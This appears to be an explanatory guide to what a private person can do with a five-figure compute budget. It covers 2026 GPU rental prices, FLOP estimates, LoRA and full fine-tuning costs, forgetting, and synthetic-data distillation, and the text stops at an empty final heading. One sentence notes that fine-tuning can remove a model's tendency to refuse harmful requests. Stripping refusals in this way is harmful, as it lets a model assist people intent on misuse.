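# What an individual can change in an AI model with $10,000 to $99,999 of computing

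## How much computing a five-figure budget buys

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and changing those numbers changes the model. The leading AI companies do this in data centres that cost billions of dollars, but the same methods work on a small scale, and cloud companies rent out the same kinds of chips by the hour. A private person with $10,000 to $99,999 can therefore do some of what the companies do. How much depends first on the amount of calculation the money buys at late-2026 prices.

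### Models, training and what counts as a change

A model's weights are the numbers it has learned. A model with 8 billion weights is small by current standards and takes up about 16 gigabytes of disk space. Its input and output are text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 words of English. Given some text, the program combines its tokens with the weights to compute how likely each possible next token is.

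Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, and usually by far the largest. The developer starts from random weights, runs a vast amount of text through the model, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The model learns grammar, facts and some programming skill this way. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand well-written legal summaries. The weights already hold most of what the task needs, so fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the computing that pretraining took.

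To fine-tune a model on rented chips, a person needs a copy of its weights. Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access to the models' answers, and some will also fine-tune a model for a customer and charge by the token. Other companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has no technical means of preventing further training.

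Modifying a model here means changing its behaviour (its tone, its format, which requests it refuses), adding an ability such as a new language or the use of a particular tool, or building a new model from random weights. The cost tends to rise in that order. The line between behaviour and ability is blurry, because a little fine-tuning sometimes brings out a skill the model already learned in pretraining. Writing a better prompt does not count as modification, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

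Engineers measure all of this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and the training compute of a model is the total number of such operations that its training took. Some laws on AI also set their thresholds in this unit. A rule of thumb links FLOP to the size of the job. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which comes to 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4. So:

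training FLOP ≈ 6 x (number of weights) x (number of tokens)

Training an 8-billion-weight model on one billion tokens therefore takes about 6 x 8 x 10^9 x 10^9, or 4.8 x 10^19 FLOP. The rule is approximate. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, the weight count should include only the weights in use.

### What an hour on a chip costs

Computing is sold by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU, a type of chip originally made for graphics, for one hour. Most price comparisons use Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The next generation's B200 is faster and has more memory. On 21 November 2026, the H100 cost $3.10 an hour and the B200 $6.94, according to chip prices published with Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a daily price index. AIMultiple, a site that compares technology products, reported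 a median B200 price of $7.99 for November, 15 percent higher.

Gaps of this size are normal and come largely from differences in what counts as a price. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported two measures of H100 rental prices. The $2.74 figure came from completed rentals at specialist AI clouds, with more weight on higher-volume rentals. The other, $3.53, was the median of 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. According to the article, the two can't be compared directly because they use different data and time windows. Still, one would expect the first to be lower, because big customers negotiate and their deals dominate a volume-weighted average. An individual mostly pays the advertised rate.

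Index publishers also weight their sources differently. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an hourly average that gives the largest clouds more weight than marketplaces and specialist clouds. This raises the index because the largest clouds charge the most. For the H100, the firm then blends in survey data on negotiated contracts, which lowers the index because those contracts are cheaper. It also rejects implausible jumps and repeats the last price when a source misses an hour, so the index is smoother than the market. AIMultiple combines physically different chips that share a model name. This matters for the H100, which comes in a slower version that plugs into an ordinary server slot (PCIe) and a faster one for purpose-built machines (SXM).

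Price figures also disagree because advertised prices can stay the same while the market changes. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from spring 2026, explains that providers of on-demand chips hold their prices for long stretches while the share of chips in use varies, and change them only when nearly all the chips are busy or too many are idle. One-year H100 contracts rose almost 40 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, while the firm's composite index went from $2.84 to $2.80. Its price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February, so someone who followed only the composite would have missed the shortage.

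### The rise in 2026

H100 prices rose that spring after a long decline. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the composite price had dropped from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, and most observers expected newer chips to push it lower. SemiAnalysis gives two main reasons for the rise. Demand jumped, mainly because of AI agents that work through long tasks and consume tokens continuously, but also because of image and video generation and the spread of open-weight models. At the same time, memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised prices by even more, and some operators delayed or dropped new clusters that would have relieved the shortage.

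List prices also rose later in the year. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), a survey of providers' price pages, found that Runpod had raised the price of its standard H100 from $3.29 to $3.99 per GPU-hour since August. Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. Lambda listed its eight-chip machine at $2.99 per GPU-hour in a 2025 snapshot and now lists it at $3.99. The price of Amazon's prepaid blocks of H100 time rose 15 percent between August and October, to $5.97.

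Prices rose faster for newer chips. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the B200's spot price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 by late April, based on data from the marketplace Ornn. Nvidia's interim chief executive and finance chief, Colette Kress, said on its 17 November earnings call that customers were also renewing long leases on older Hopper chips, the H100's generation, at up to twice the original price, according to the Chinese finance site 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Nvidia has an interest in saying this, since higher lease prices support the value of the chips it has sold.

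Some evidence suggests that prices may not keep rising. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Silicon Data's H100 index moved by 7.6 percent in the week to 21 November. Prices in this market stay accurate for a few weeks at most, and it would be a mistake to assume they will keep rising at the year's rate.

A listed price doesn't guarantee that a chip is available, either. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a rating of GPU clouds (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), stated in late September that "GPU supply has gone to zero". That wasn't literally true, since IntuitionLabs reports that a query on 10 October still found single H100s on offer at the marketplace Vast.ai. The shortage seems to have been worst for buyers who wanted many connected chips at once. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in the spring, half the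 providers it asked had none left. Someone who needs one to eight chips has better odds, though some of the bigger specialist clouds had by then stopped renting out single machines.

### Where to rent, and whether to buy

The most expensive seller charges about seven times as much as the cheapest for the same chip. The table lists the on-demand prices for the faster H100 that IntuitionLabs collected around 10 October, and adds how many hours $30,000 would buy.

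| Kind of seller | Offer | Price per H100-hour | Hours for $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Vast.ai, single chip, unverified host | $1.68 | 17,900 |
| Marketplace | Runpod Community Cloud | $2.69 | 11,200 |
| Specialist cloud | Runpod Secure Cloud; Lambda (eight chips) | $3.99 | 7,500 |
| Specialist cloud | Nebius | $4.50 | 6,700 |
| Specialist cloud | CoreWeave (eight chips) | $6.16 | 4,900 |
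| Largest clouds | Amazon (eight chips) | $6.88 | 4,400 |
| Largest clouds | Oracle (eight chips) | $10.00 | 3,000 |
| Largest clouds | Google (eight chips) | $11.06 | 2,700 |
| Largest clouds | Microsoft Azure (eight chips) | $12.29 | 2,400 |

On a marketplace, independent owners rent out chips they are not using. The renter pays little but accepts more risk, because a stranger controls the machine and may have a slow connection or switch it off. Specialist clouds such as Lambda and CoreWeave run their own data centres and sell mainly AI computing. The largest clouds charge more, and much of their appeal is that firms already keep their data and security arrangements there, which matters little to an individual.

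The same companies also sell idle capacity for far less than their list prices. Azure's single-chip H100 machine lists at $6.98 an hour but costs $1.29 as a "spot" rental, which Azure can take back at short notice. Training survives such interruptions if the program saves its progress often. Someone willing to wait can therefore rent from one of the most expensive sellers for less than the marketplace price, if capacity is available.

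Lambda rents connected clusters of 16 or more H100s for a minimum of two weeks, at $5.54 to $6.16 per GPU-hour. The smallest such rental is 16 chips for 336 hours, or 5,376 GPU-hours, which costs about $30,000 to $33,000. A single machine with eight chips is the natural unit for most budgets between $10,000 and $99,999.

IntuitionLabs repeats a price of $25,000 to $40,000 for one H100 and compares it with renting the chip around the clock at $3 an hour, or $2,160 a month. At those prices, buying would pay for itself in one to two years. But the purchase price is second-hand and dates from before server makers raised their prices, so it may well be too low. IntuitionLabs also cites $1,000 to $2,000 a month for electricity, which would fit a whole eight-chip server but cannot be right for one chip. One H100 draws about 700 watts and uses perhaps $80 of power a month at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

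Even on the favourable figures, $99,000 buys only two or three H100s, without the server to put them in. Three chips running nonstop for a year provide about 26,000 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, the same money rents 33,000 GPU-hours, which the renter can use within six months on one machine. Renting is therefore better for a single project. Buying is better only for someone who will keep the chips busy well into a second year, or who counts on selling them later (the lease renewals that Kress described are some evidence that old chips hold their value better than people assumed).

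### From dollars to operations

Very different kinds of training can be compared at a fixed rate, here $3 per H100 GPU-hour at 40 percent utilisation. The price is between the October measures of $2.74 and $3.53 and close to Silicon Data's $3.10. It is somewhat low for an individual, who would pay $3.99 at Lambda, and somewhat high for anyone willing to use marketplaces.

Utilisation needs a word of explanation. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the H100 can perform at most about 989 x 10^12 FLOP per second. No real training run gets there, because the chip spends part of its time waiting, for data from its own memory or for results from its neighbours. Forty percent of the peak is a reasonable figure for well-configured software on a common type of model. The conversion then goes in three steps:

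- 989 x 10^12 FLOP per second x 0.4 = about 396 x 10^12 FLOP per second
- 396 x 10^12 x 3,600 seconds = about 1.4 x 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour
- 1.4 x 10^18 ÷ $3 = about 4.7 x 10^17 FLOP per dollar

At this rate, the earlier example of 8 billion weights and one billion tokens takes 34 GPU-hours and costs about $100. Three budgets serve as reference points: $10,000, $30,000 and $99,000. The first buys about 3,300 GPU-hours, or roughly 5 x 10^21 FLOP, which takes 17 days on one eight-chip machine. The second buys about 10,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 1.4 x 10^22 FLOP, and takes 52 days. The third buys about 33,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 5 x 10^22 FLOP, and takes just under six months, so at the upper end time is a constraint as well as money.

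How far should anyone trust these numbers? The table moves the price and the utilisation up and down by half.

| Assumption | $10,000 | $30,000 | $99,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rate ($3, 40%) | 4.7 x 10^21 | 1.4 x 10^22 | 4.7 x 10^22 |
| Price $1.50 | 9.5 x 10^21 | 2.8 x 10^22 | 9.4 x 10^22 |
| Price $4.50 | 3.2 x 10^21 | 9.5 x 10^21 | 3.1 x 10^22 |
| Utilisation 20% | 2.4 x 10^21 | 7.1 x 10^21 | 2.3 x 10^22 |
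| Utilisation 60% | 7.1 x 10^21 | 2.1 x 10^22 | 7.0 x 10^22 |
| $4.50 and 20% | 1.6 x 10^21 | 4.7 x 10^21 | 1.6 x 10^22 |
| $1.50 and 60% | 1.4 x 10^22 | 4.3 x 10^22 | 1.4 x 10^23 |

These prices are all realistic. Nebius charges $4.50, and $1.50 is between Azure's spot rate and the cheapest marketplace offer. An unusual model or careless settings can easily reduce utilisation to 20 percent, while 60 percent is hard to reach. The best combination of price and utilisation gives nine times as much computation per dollar as the worst, so someone who finds low prices and uses the hardware well can get nearly as much from $10,000 as a careless spender would get from $99,000. The results still stay within roughly a factor of three of the reference rate, which is precise enough for questions where the alternatives differ by factors of a hundred.

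Chips differ less in cost per FLOP than in hourly price. A B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and costs 2.2 times as much on Silicon Data's readings, so a FLOP costs nearly the same on either. The B200's advantage is its larger memory, which lets a bigger model fit on fewer chips. The older A100 costs only $1.64 an hour, but it has less than a third of the H100's speed, so each FLOP costs about two thirds more. The slower PCIe version of the H100 saves little per FLOP, because Runpod charges 28 percent less for it but its peak speed is about 24 percent lower.

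### One run and a whole project

All these calculations leave out the rented hours that don't go into the finished model, and every project has some. Developers' published costs often cover only the final, successful training run. Before that run, the person does small pilot runs to try different settings (above all the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights) and different mixtures of data. Some runs crash. In others, training becomes unstable and the model gets worse, perhaps days into the run. Testing the result also takes chip time.

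An eight-chip machine costs $24 an hour at the reference rate even when it is idle. Someone who starts a job on Friday evening, loses it to a bug within minutes and notices on Monday morning has spent about $1,400, or 14 percent of a $10,000 budget. Storage adds a smaller but steady charge. A saved state from which training can resume holds more than the weights, and for an 8-billion-weight model it takes over 100 gigabytes. A careful person keeps several, and the cloud company bills for them even when the chips are off.

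It is hard to say in general how much of the budget will be left for the final run. If half is left, the $30,000 budget buys about 7 x 10^21 FLOP for that run, but half is a guess. A person who follows a published recipe on a familiar model might spend very little on tests and mistakes, while a beginner trying something new could spend most of the budget on them. The size of the run matters more than the exact share. Even the smallest budget covers a hundred fine-tuning runs at $100 each, which leaves room to learn by trial and error. Someone who plans a single $90,000 run has less than $10,000 left for tests and mistakes, and cannot afford to repeat the run.

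## Fine-tuning an existing model on chosen examples

Most of those $100 runs would be supervised fine-tuning, in which a person trains the model on examples of the answers they want. Each example pairs an input with a good output, such as a customer's email and the reply an experienced employee would write. A few thousand pairs are enough for many tasks.

### How a model learns from an example

The program feeds the email and the reply into the model together. At each position in the reply, it looks up the probability the model gave the token that actually comes next. The error at that position, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. A probability of 20 percent gives a loss of 1.6, 50 percent gives 0.7 and 100 percent gives zero. The program averages the loss over the whole reply. It usually ignores the email's tokens, because the model doesn't need to learn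 to write customers' emails.

The program then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. An optimiser, usually one called Adam, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam stores two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to steady the adjustments.

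As in pretraining, the program adjusts the weights once per batch, so with 5,000 examples in batches of 16, it makes 313 adjustments in one pass over the dataset. Afterwards the model gives a higher probability to replies like those in the examples, even for emails that were not in the dataset.

### Training every weight, or a small addition

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. The main alternative is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large matrices, and LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

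W' = W + (α/r) x BA

Training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A, and leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At a rank r of 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, 1.6 percent as many. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the program can add the two, with the constant α scaling BA. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins. However, BA can combine only 32 independent patterns of change, while adjusting W directly could combine up to 4,096. After training, B and A form an adapter, a small file that works only with the original model.

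LoRA's biggest advantage is that it saves memory. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, count at least 12 bytes per weight for full fine-tuning: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages. LoRA needs gradients and averages only for the adapter. The table assumes an adapter 1 percent the size of the model.

| What must fit in memory | 8 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
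|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning: weights | 16 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Full fine-tuning: gradients | 16 GB | 2,000 GB |
| Full fine-tuning: optimiser state | 64 GB | 8,000 GB |
| Full fine-tuning: total | 96 GB | 12,000 GB |
| LoRA: original weights | 16 GB | 2,000 GB |
| LoRA: adapter with its gradients and optimiser state | 1 GB | 120 GB |
| LoRA: total | 17 GB | 2,120 GB |
| LoRA: total with the original weights stored in 4 bits | 5 GB | 620 GB |

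These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results the program keeps for the backward calculation. Activations take more memory when a batch has more or longer examples.

Full fine-tuning of the smaller model needs two H100s, while LoRA fits on one with plenty of room. For a model with a trillion weights, full fine-tuning would take 150 H100s just to hold the numbers in memory. *Finetune Kimi K2.5 VL in NeMo Automodel*, by HuiyingLi, gives a recipe for fine-tuning the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 with Nvidia's training software on 256 H100s. Renting that many costs $768 an hour at the reference rate, so $99,000 would pay for five days, if anyone would rent them to an individual.

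With LoRA, a model of the same size can fit on a single machine. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is barely enough, but eight H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) have 1,128 GB. A developer who posts as addiefoote8 reports training Kimi K2 Thinking, also this size, on one machine with eight H200s. The 1 percent assumption matters here because a mixture-of-experts model has many separate blocks of weights, and each needs its own adapter. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) put rank-64 adapters on every block of a 30-billion-weight model of this kind, and the adapters came to 8.4 percent of the model's size. At that share, a trillion-weight model's adapter would need about 1,000 GB, so the person would have to choose a lower rank.

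LoRA also saves some calculation. Full fine-tuning takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, 2 of which compute the weight's own gradient. LoRA skips nearly all of those 2 because it doesn't change the original weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts LoRA's total at slightly over two thirds of full fine-tuning's, or about 4 FLOP.

### Full fine-tuning on a single chip

Several systems from 2026 make full fine-tuning possible with far less GPU memory. They keep the weights and optimiser state in the server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and much larger. In MegaTrain, the GPU receives one layer at a time, does the calculation for that layer and sends the gradients back, and the server's main processor updates the weights. The server sends the next layer while the GPU is working on the current one. Yuan and colleagues trained a 120-billion-weight model this way on one H200, in a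 server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, and *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same result on the same hardware.

All this copying slows training. *LazyTrain* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay with a solver that decides before training, for each layer, whether to keep its activations on the GPU, move them to ordinary memory or disk, or discard them and recalculate them later. LazyTrain fully fine-tuned a 27-billion-weight model on one H800 (the version of the H100 made for the Chinese market) at 1,361 tokens per second, 1.24 times as fast as MegaTrain. By the 12-byte rule, that model would normally need 324 GB of GPU memory, or five H100s. LazyTrain used 69 GB of GPU memory and 362 GB of ordinary memory.

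The run covered about 277,000 maths problems. If each problem filled its allotted 1,024 tokens, the run took about 58 hours and would cost about $170 at the reference rate. The same system also worked on an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with 24 GB of memory, but it processed 174 tokens per second, so the same run would take 19 days.

Other methods also reduce the graphics-card memory that fine-tuning needs. *ChunkFT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-weight model into 13.7 GB. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) reports fine-tuning models of more than 123 billion weights on one RTX 4090, the gaming card that followed the 3090. Ordinary memory then becomes the limit. Wu and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-weight model needs about 1,320 GB of it with standard optimiser settings, or about 680 GB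 if Adam's averages take 8 bits each instead of 32. A trillion-weight model would need several times more than the 2 terabytes in their test server, so full fine-tuning at that size still takes a cluster. LoRA needs less memory, and kvcache-ai's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes how to use it to fine-tune a 671-billion-weight model with two to four RTX 4090s and a large amount of ordinary memory.

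### What a run costs

The cost of a run follows from three numbers:

cost = tokens in the dataset x passes over it x price per token

Full fine-tuning of a model with 8 billion weights takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, which costs about $0.10 per million tokens on rented chips at the reference rate. LoRA lowers this to about $0.07.

Managed services quote the price directly. Tinker, the fine-tuning service of the AI company Thinking Machines, runs the model on its own chips and charges per million tokens trained. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* currently lists training at $0.44 for Qwen3-8B, $4.84 for Kimi K2.6 (a trillion weights), and $32 for Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion). The first two prices date from July 2026, when training rates rose by about a tenth. Tinker offers only LoRA, which lets many customers share one copy of the original weights, each with a separate adapter. Fireworks,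 a competitor, also sells training by the token this way.

| Method | Price per million tokens | $10,000 buys | $30,000 buys | $99,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented H100s, 8 billion weights, full fine-tuning | $0.10 | 100 billion tokens | 300 billion | 990 billion |
| Rented H100s, 8 billion weights, LoRA | $0.067 | 150 billion | 450 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Tinker, Qwen3-8B, LoRA | $0.44 | 23 billion | 68 billion | 225 billion |
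| Tinker, Kimi K2.6, LoRA | $4.84 | 2.1 billion | 6.2 billion | 20 billion |
| Tinker, Kimi K3.1 Pro, LoRA | $32 | 0.31 billion | 0.94 billion | 3.1 billion |

Most fine-tuning costs far less than $10,000. Training on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with two passes, uses 20 million tokens. That run costs $2 for an 8-billion-weight model on rented chips, $9 for Qwen3-8B on Tinker, $97 for Kimi K2.6 and $640 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. With $10,000, an individual could pay for a hundred such runs on Kimi K2.6, or for a single run on a million examples. Few individuals have a million good examples, and making them can easily cost more than training on them.

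Tinker prices a mixture-of-experts model by the number of weights it uses for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion weights, and training it costs only 18 percent more than training Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all 27 billion of its weights for every token. The version of Kimi K2.6 that accepts longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens at a time, costs $15.40 per million tokens, over three times the price of the standard version. Tinker also charges the training price for checking the loss on held-out examples when the check runs through the training program.

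For a small model, renting a GPU is several times cheaper than using Tinker. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates $0.09 per million tokens for LoRA on an 8-billion-weight model with a rented A100. Huynh's employer, Beam, rents out GPUs and so has an interest in the comparison, but the estimate is plausible because it implies 40 percent utilisation, the same as the reference rate. The saving depends on keeping the chip busy, since Tinker doesn't charge for idle time. Huynh puts the break-even point at 40 to 50 percent use, but by Huynh's own prices, renting is already cheaper if the chip trains for about a fifth of the paid hours.

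For the largest models, whether renting GPUs is cheaper than using Tinker depends on the software. Based on the FLOP count, LoRA on Kimi K2.6 should cost $0.27 per million tokens. The code that addiefoote8 describes reached 6,660 tokens per second on eight H200s, about 11 percent utilisation. That would cost $1.00 per million tokens at the reference rate (somewhat more in practice, as H200s cost more than H100s), which is well below Tinker's price. But an early version of the code ran at only 125 tokens per second, which would cost $53 per million tokens, eleven times Tinker's price. Someone without much engineering experience would probably do better to use Tinker.

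### How much LoRA gives up

In September 2025, John Schulman and Thinking Machines compared the loss from LoRA with that from full fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA did equally well if the adapters covered all the layers and were large enough for the amount of information in the data. Many earlier users had adapted only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times higher, so someone who reuses the settings from full fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that LoRA performs badly.

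The right adapter size depends on how much training data there is. Thinking Machines cites evidence that a model can store about 2 bits per weight, and estimates that typical text holds about 1 bit per token that the model could not already predict. On an 8-billion-weight model, an adapter of rank 32, Tinker's default, has about 87 million weights, so it could store the new information in about 175 million tokens. This estimate is cautious, because a model can learn a task without memorising every example. Training on that many tokens costs $77 on Tinker with Qwen3-8B, so a person with $10,000 and a very large dataset could fill the adapter long before spending all the money. The model would keep learning after that, but less efficiently.

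Others have confirmed the main result on a narrower range of tasks. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B with 6,400 examples, with the same tenfold difference in learning rate. Baseten (2025), a company that hosts models, trained a model to write up clinical notes and found that adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning even at 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, the most cited replication, tested a 3-billion-weight model on reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about learning from examples.

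O'Neill and colleagues, who also work at Baseten, trained nine models on four customers' tasks. In all 72 matched comparisons, full fine-tuning had a loss at least as low as LoRA's. But LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement, and its answers scored as well or better when another model graded them. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews older work in which LoRA was 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. A difference of that size would be noticeable in few individual projects.

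The gap is larger when the new material is far from what the model saw in pretraining. In a 2024 experiment covered in the same review, Llama 2 trained with rank-256 adapters matched full fine-tuning at following instructions, but not when the researchers continued pretraining on large amounts of new text. *LLiMba* (2026) cites this result as its reason for using full fine-tuning to teach a 3-billion-weight model Sardinian, a language with little written material. Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits made the job fit on one RTX 4090, and the run took 5.5 hours. The run would cost less than $17 even at the H100's price.

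### What fine-tuning changes reliably

Fine-tuning works best for narrow tasks with a consistent kind of answer. It raised scores by 0.32 to 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1, on three of the four tasks that O'Neill and colleagues tested. The fourth barely improved because the original model already did it well. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with their originals. Eight models trained on worked maths solutions went from 11 to 56 percent on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Eight trained on programming went from 20 to 56 percent on a coding test.

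Some published gains are less impressive than they look. Yuan and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on maths problems from 33 to 89 percent. They split the problems at random into training and test sets, but the collection contains many rewritten versions of the same questions, so the model probably trained on questions very similar to those in its test.

Style and format are also easy to change. kvcache-ai reports adapting a model's tone and manner of speech within hours. According to *Stick to What You Know* (2026), fine-tuning strongly affects when a model answers, how much detail it gives and how confident it sounds. Fine-tuning can likewise remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

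### Damage to other abilities

Fine-tuning a model on one task usually makes it worse at others. Tang and colleagues trained three models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description, and measured an average drop of 33 percentage points in abilities outside that task. One of the fine-tuned models gives a carbohydrate value even for "Hello, world!". Fine-tuning reduced the share of inputs unrelated to food that Qwen3-8B recognised as such from 99.6 percent to 10.7 percent. It also reduced how often the models answered a description in another language in that language, from 77 percent to 2 percent.

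O'Neill and colleagues saw the same pattern in their customers' four tasks, where training on any one lowered the scores on the other three by 0.05 to 0.44. More passes made the damage worse. On a test of following simple instructions about format and length, Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 after two passes over a customer-support dataset and 0.34 after eight, while scores on the trained tasks held steady or rose somewhat. The loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two passes. Training on 5,000 new examples instead of making a second pass over the first 5,000 gave a lower loss in every comparison.

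It is less clear whether LoRA protects a model's other abilities. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which LoRA protected them because it changed the model's outputs less. But O'Neill and colleagues found about the same loss of instruction-following with both methods. They compared the methods on identical tasks with well-chosen learning rates, so their result is probably the better guide for a short run on a narrow task.

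A fine-tuned model may retain much of the ability it appears to have lost. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. When the models were trained further on sentences that never used some of the rules, they soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representation of the rules faded only after much longer training. Large models may behave somewhat differently.

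Tang and colleagues found a way to limit the damage without further training. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model then sees both the question and that answer and writes the final reply. This kept 92 percent of the gain from fine-tuning and stayed within 2.2 points of the original on general abilities, on average. Every question requires two model runs. The method also works when the final reply comes from a stronger model that the user can't fine-tune. For example, answers from a fine-tuned model with only 4 billion weights reduced the nutrition errors of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash by about a fifth.

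### New facts

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts. A model needs to meet a fact many times, in different wordings, to learn it reliably, and fine-tuning datasets rarely repeat facts this way. *Stick to What You Know* argues that training on answers full of unfamiliar facts teaches the model to make confident claims it has no knowledge to support. It proposes rewriting the training answers so that they contain only what the model already knows.

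Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate about old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model learned that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, and then began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This didn't happen when the invented place had a meaningless code for a name, even with many new facts, so the mistakes seem to come from the similarity between new and old names. If the task requires no new facts, freezing some of the weights during training reduces the problem. If the task does require new facts, an extra penalty during training can keep the model's answers close to its earlier ones.

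A model doesn't always learn even the examples it is fine-tuned on. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) identifies five causes: the model lacks background knowledge, the examples contradict what it learned in pretraining, they contradict each other, later examples overwrite earlier ones, or the training was too short. More passes over the examples mainly help with the last cause, and they add to the damage fine-tuning does to the model's other abilities. It makes sense to check the failed examples for contradictions before paying for more passes, since the check costs almost nothing.

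## Generating a training dataset with other models

Training a small model on 10,000 examples can cost as little as $2, but a person writing those examples at ten minutes each would need almost 1,700 hours. The usual alternative is to have another model write them. Researchers call such examples synthetic data.

### From questions to a finished dataset

A person first collects prompts, which are the questions or tasks that the finished model should handle. Prompts can come from textbooks, forums and past exams, or a model can write them. The person then sends each prompt to a capable model, discards the bad answers and trains their own model on the rest.

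In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, about half of them maths problems from websites. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking answered each one and wrote out its reasoning. The researchers then removed duplicates, along with any question that shared a sequence of eight words with the tests they planned to use, because a model trained on test questions can score well by remembering them. They next removed failed requests and badly formatted examples, which left 51,581 questions. They also dropped every question that either of two existing models could solve, which left 24,496. They picked 1,000 of these, spread over 50 subjects, with a preference for questions that had led to long reasoning.

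A program can check some answers, by comparing the final number in a maths problem or running tests on a piece of code. For summaries or advice, a second model usually acts as the judge. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a model write each prompt as a different invented person, to vary the prompts. The model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judging model was asked 32 times which was better. The order of the answers was shuffled each time, because judging models tend to favour one position. About 90 percent of the votes agreed with the majority, so the verdicts were stable, though not necessarily right.

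An AI agent can also run the whole process. In *AutoSFT* (2026), an agent prepares a dataset, fine-tunes a model on it, looks at the test results and tries again. The agent and the model that writes the data cost about $95 a round, or $1,900 for a full run. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for five runs and leave about $500 for training.

### What counts as distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The *s1* dataset is distilled from Gemini. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded answers and sorted questions by subject for the dataset, but this was not distillation from Claude because none of its text went into the examples. Synthetic data is a broader category that includes instructions, dialogues, reasoning and whole training corpora, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A model that rewrites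 human documents, or writes examples for its own further training, produces synthetic data without a stronger teacher.

There is also a stricter form of distillation. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss depends only on the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. In the strict form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible token v:

loss = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

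Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for v and p(v) is the student's. Training on the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information per token, but companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide them in full. For most individuals, distillation therefore means fine-tuning on text the teacher generates.

### What 100,000 examples cost

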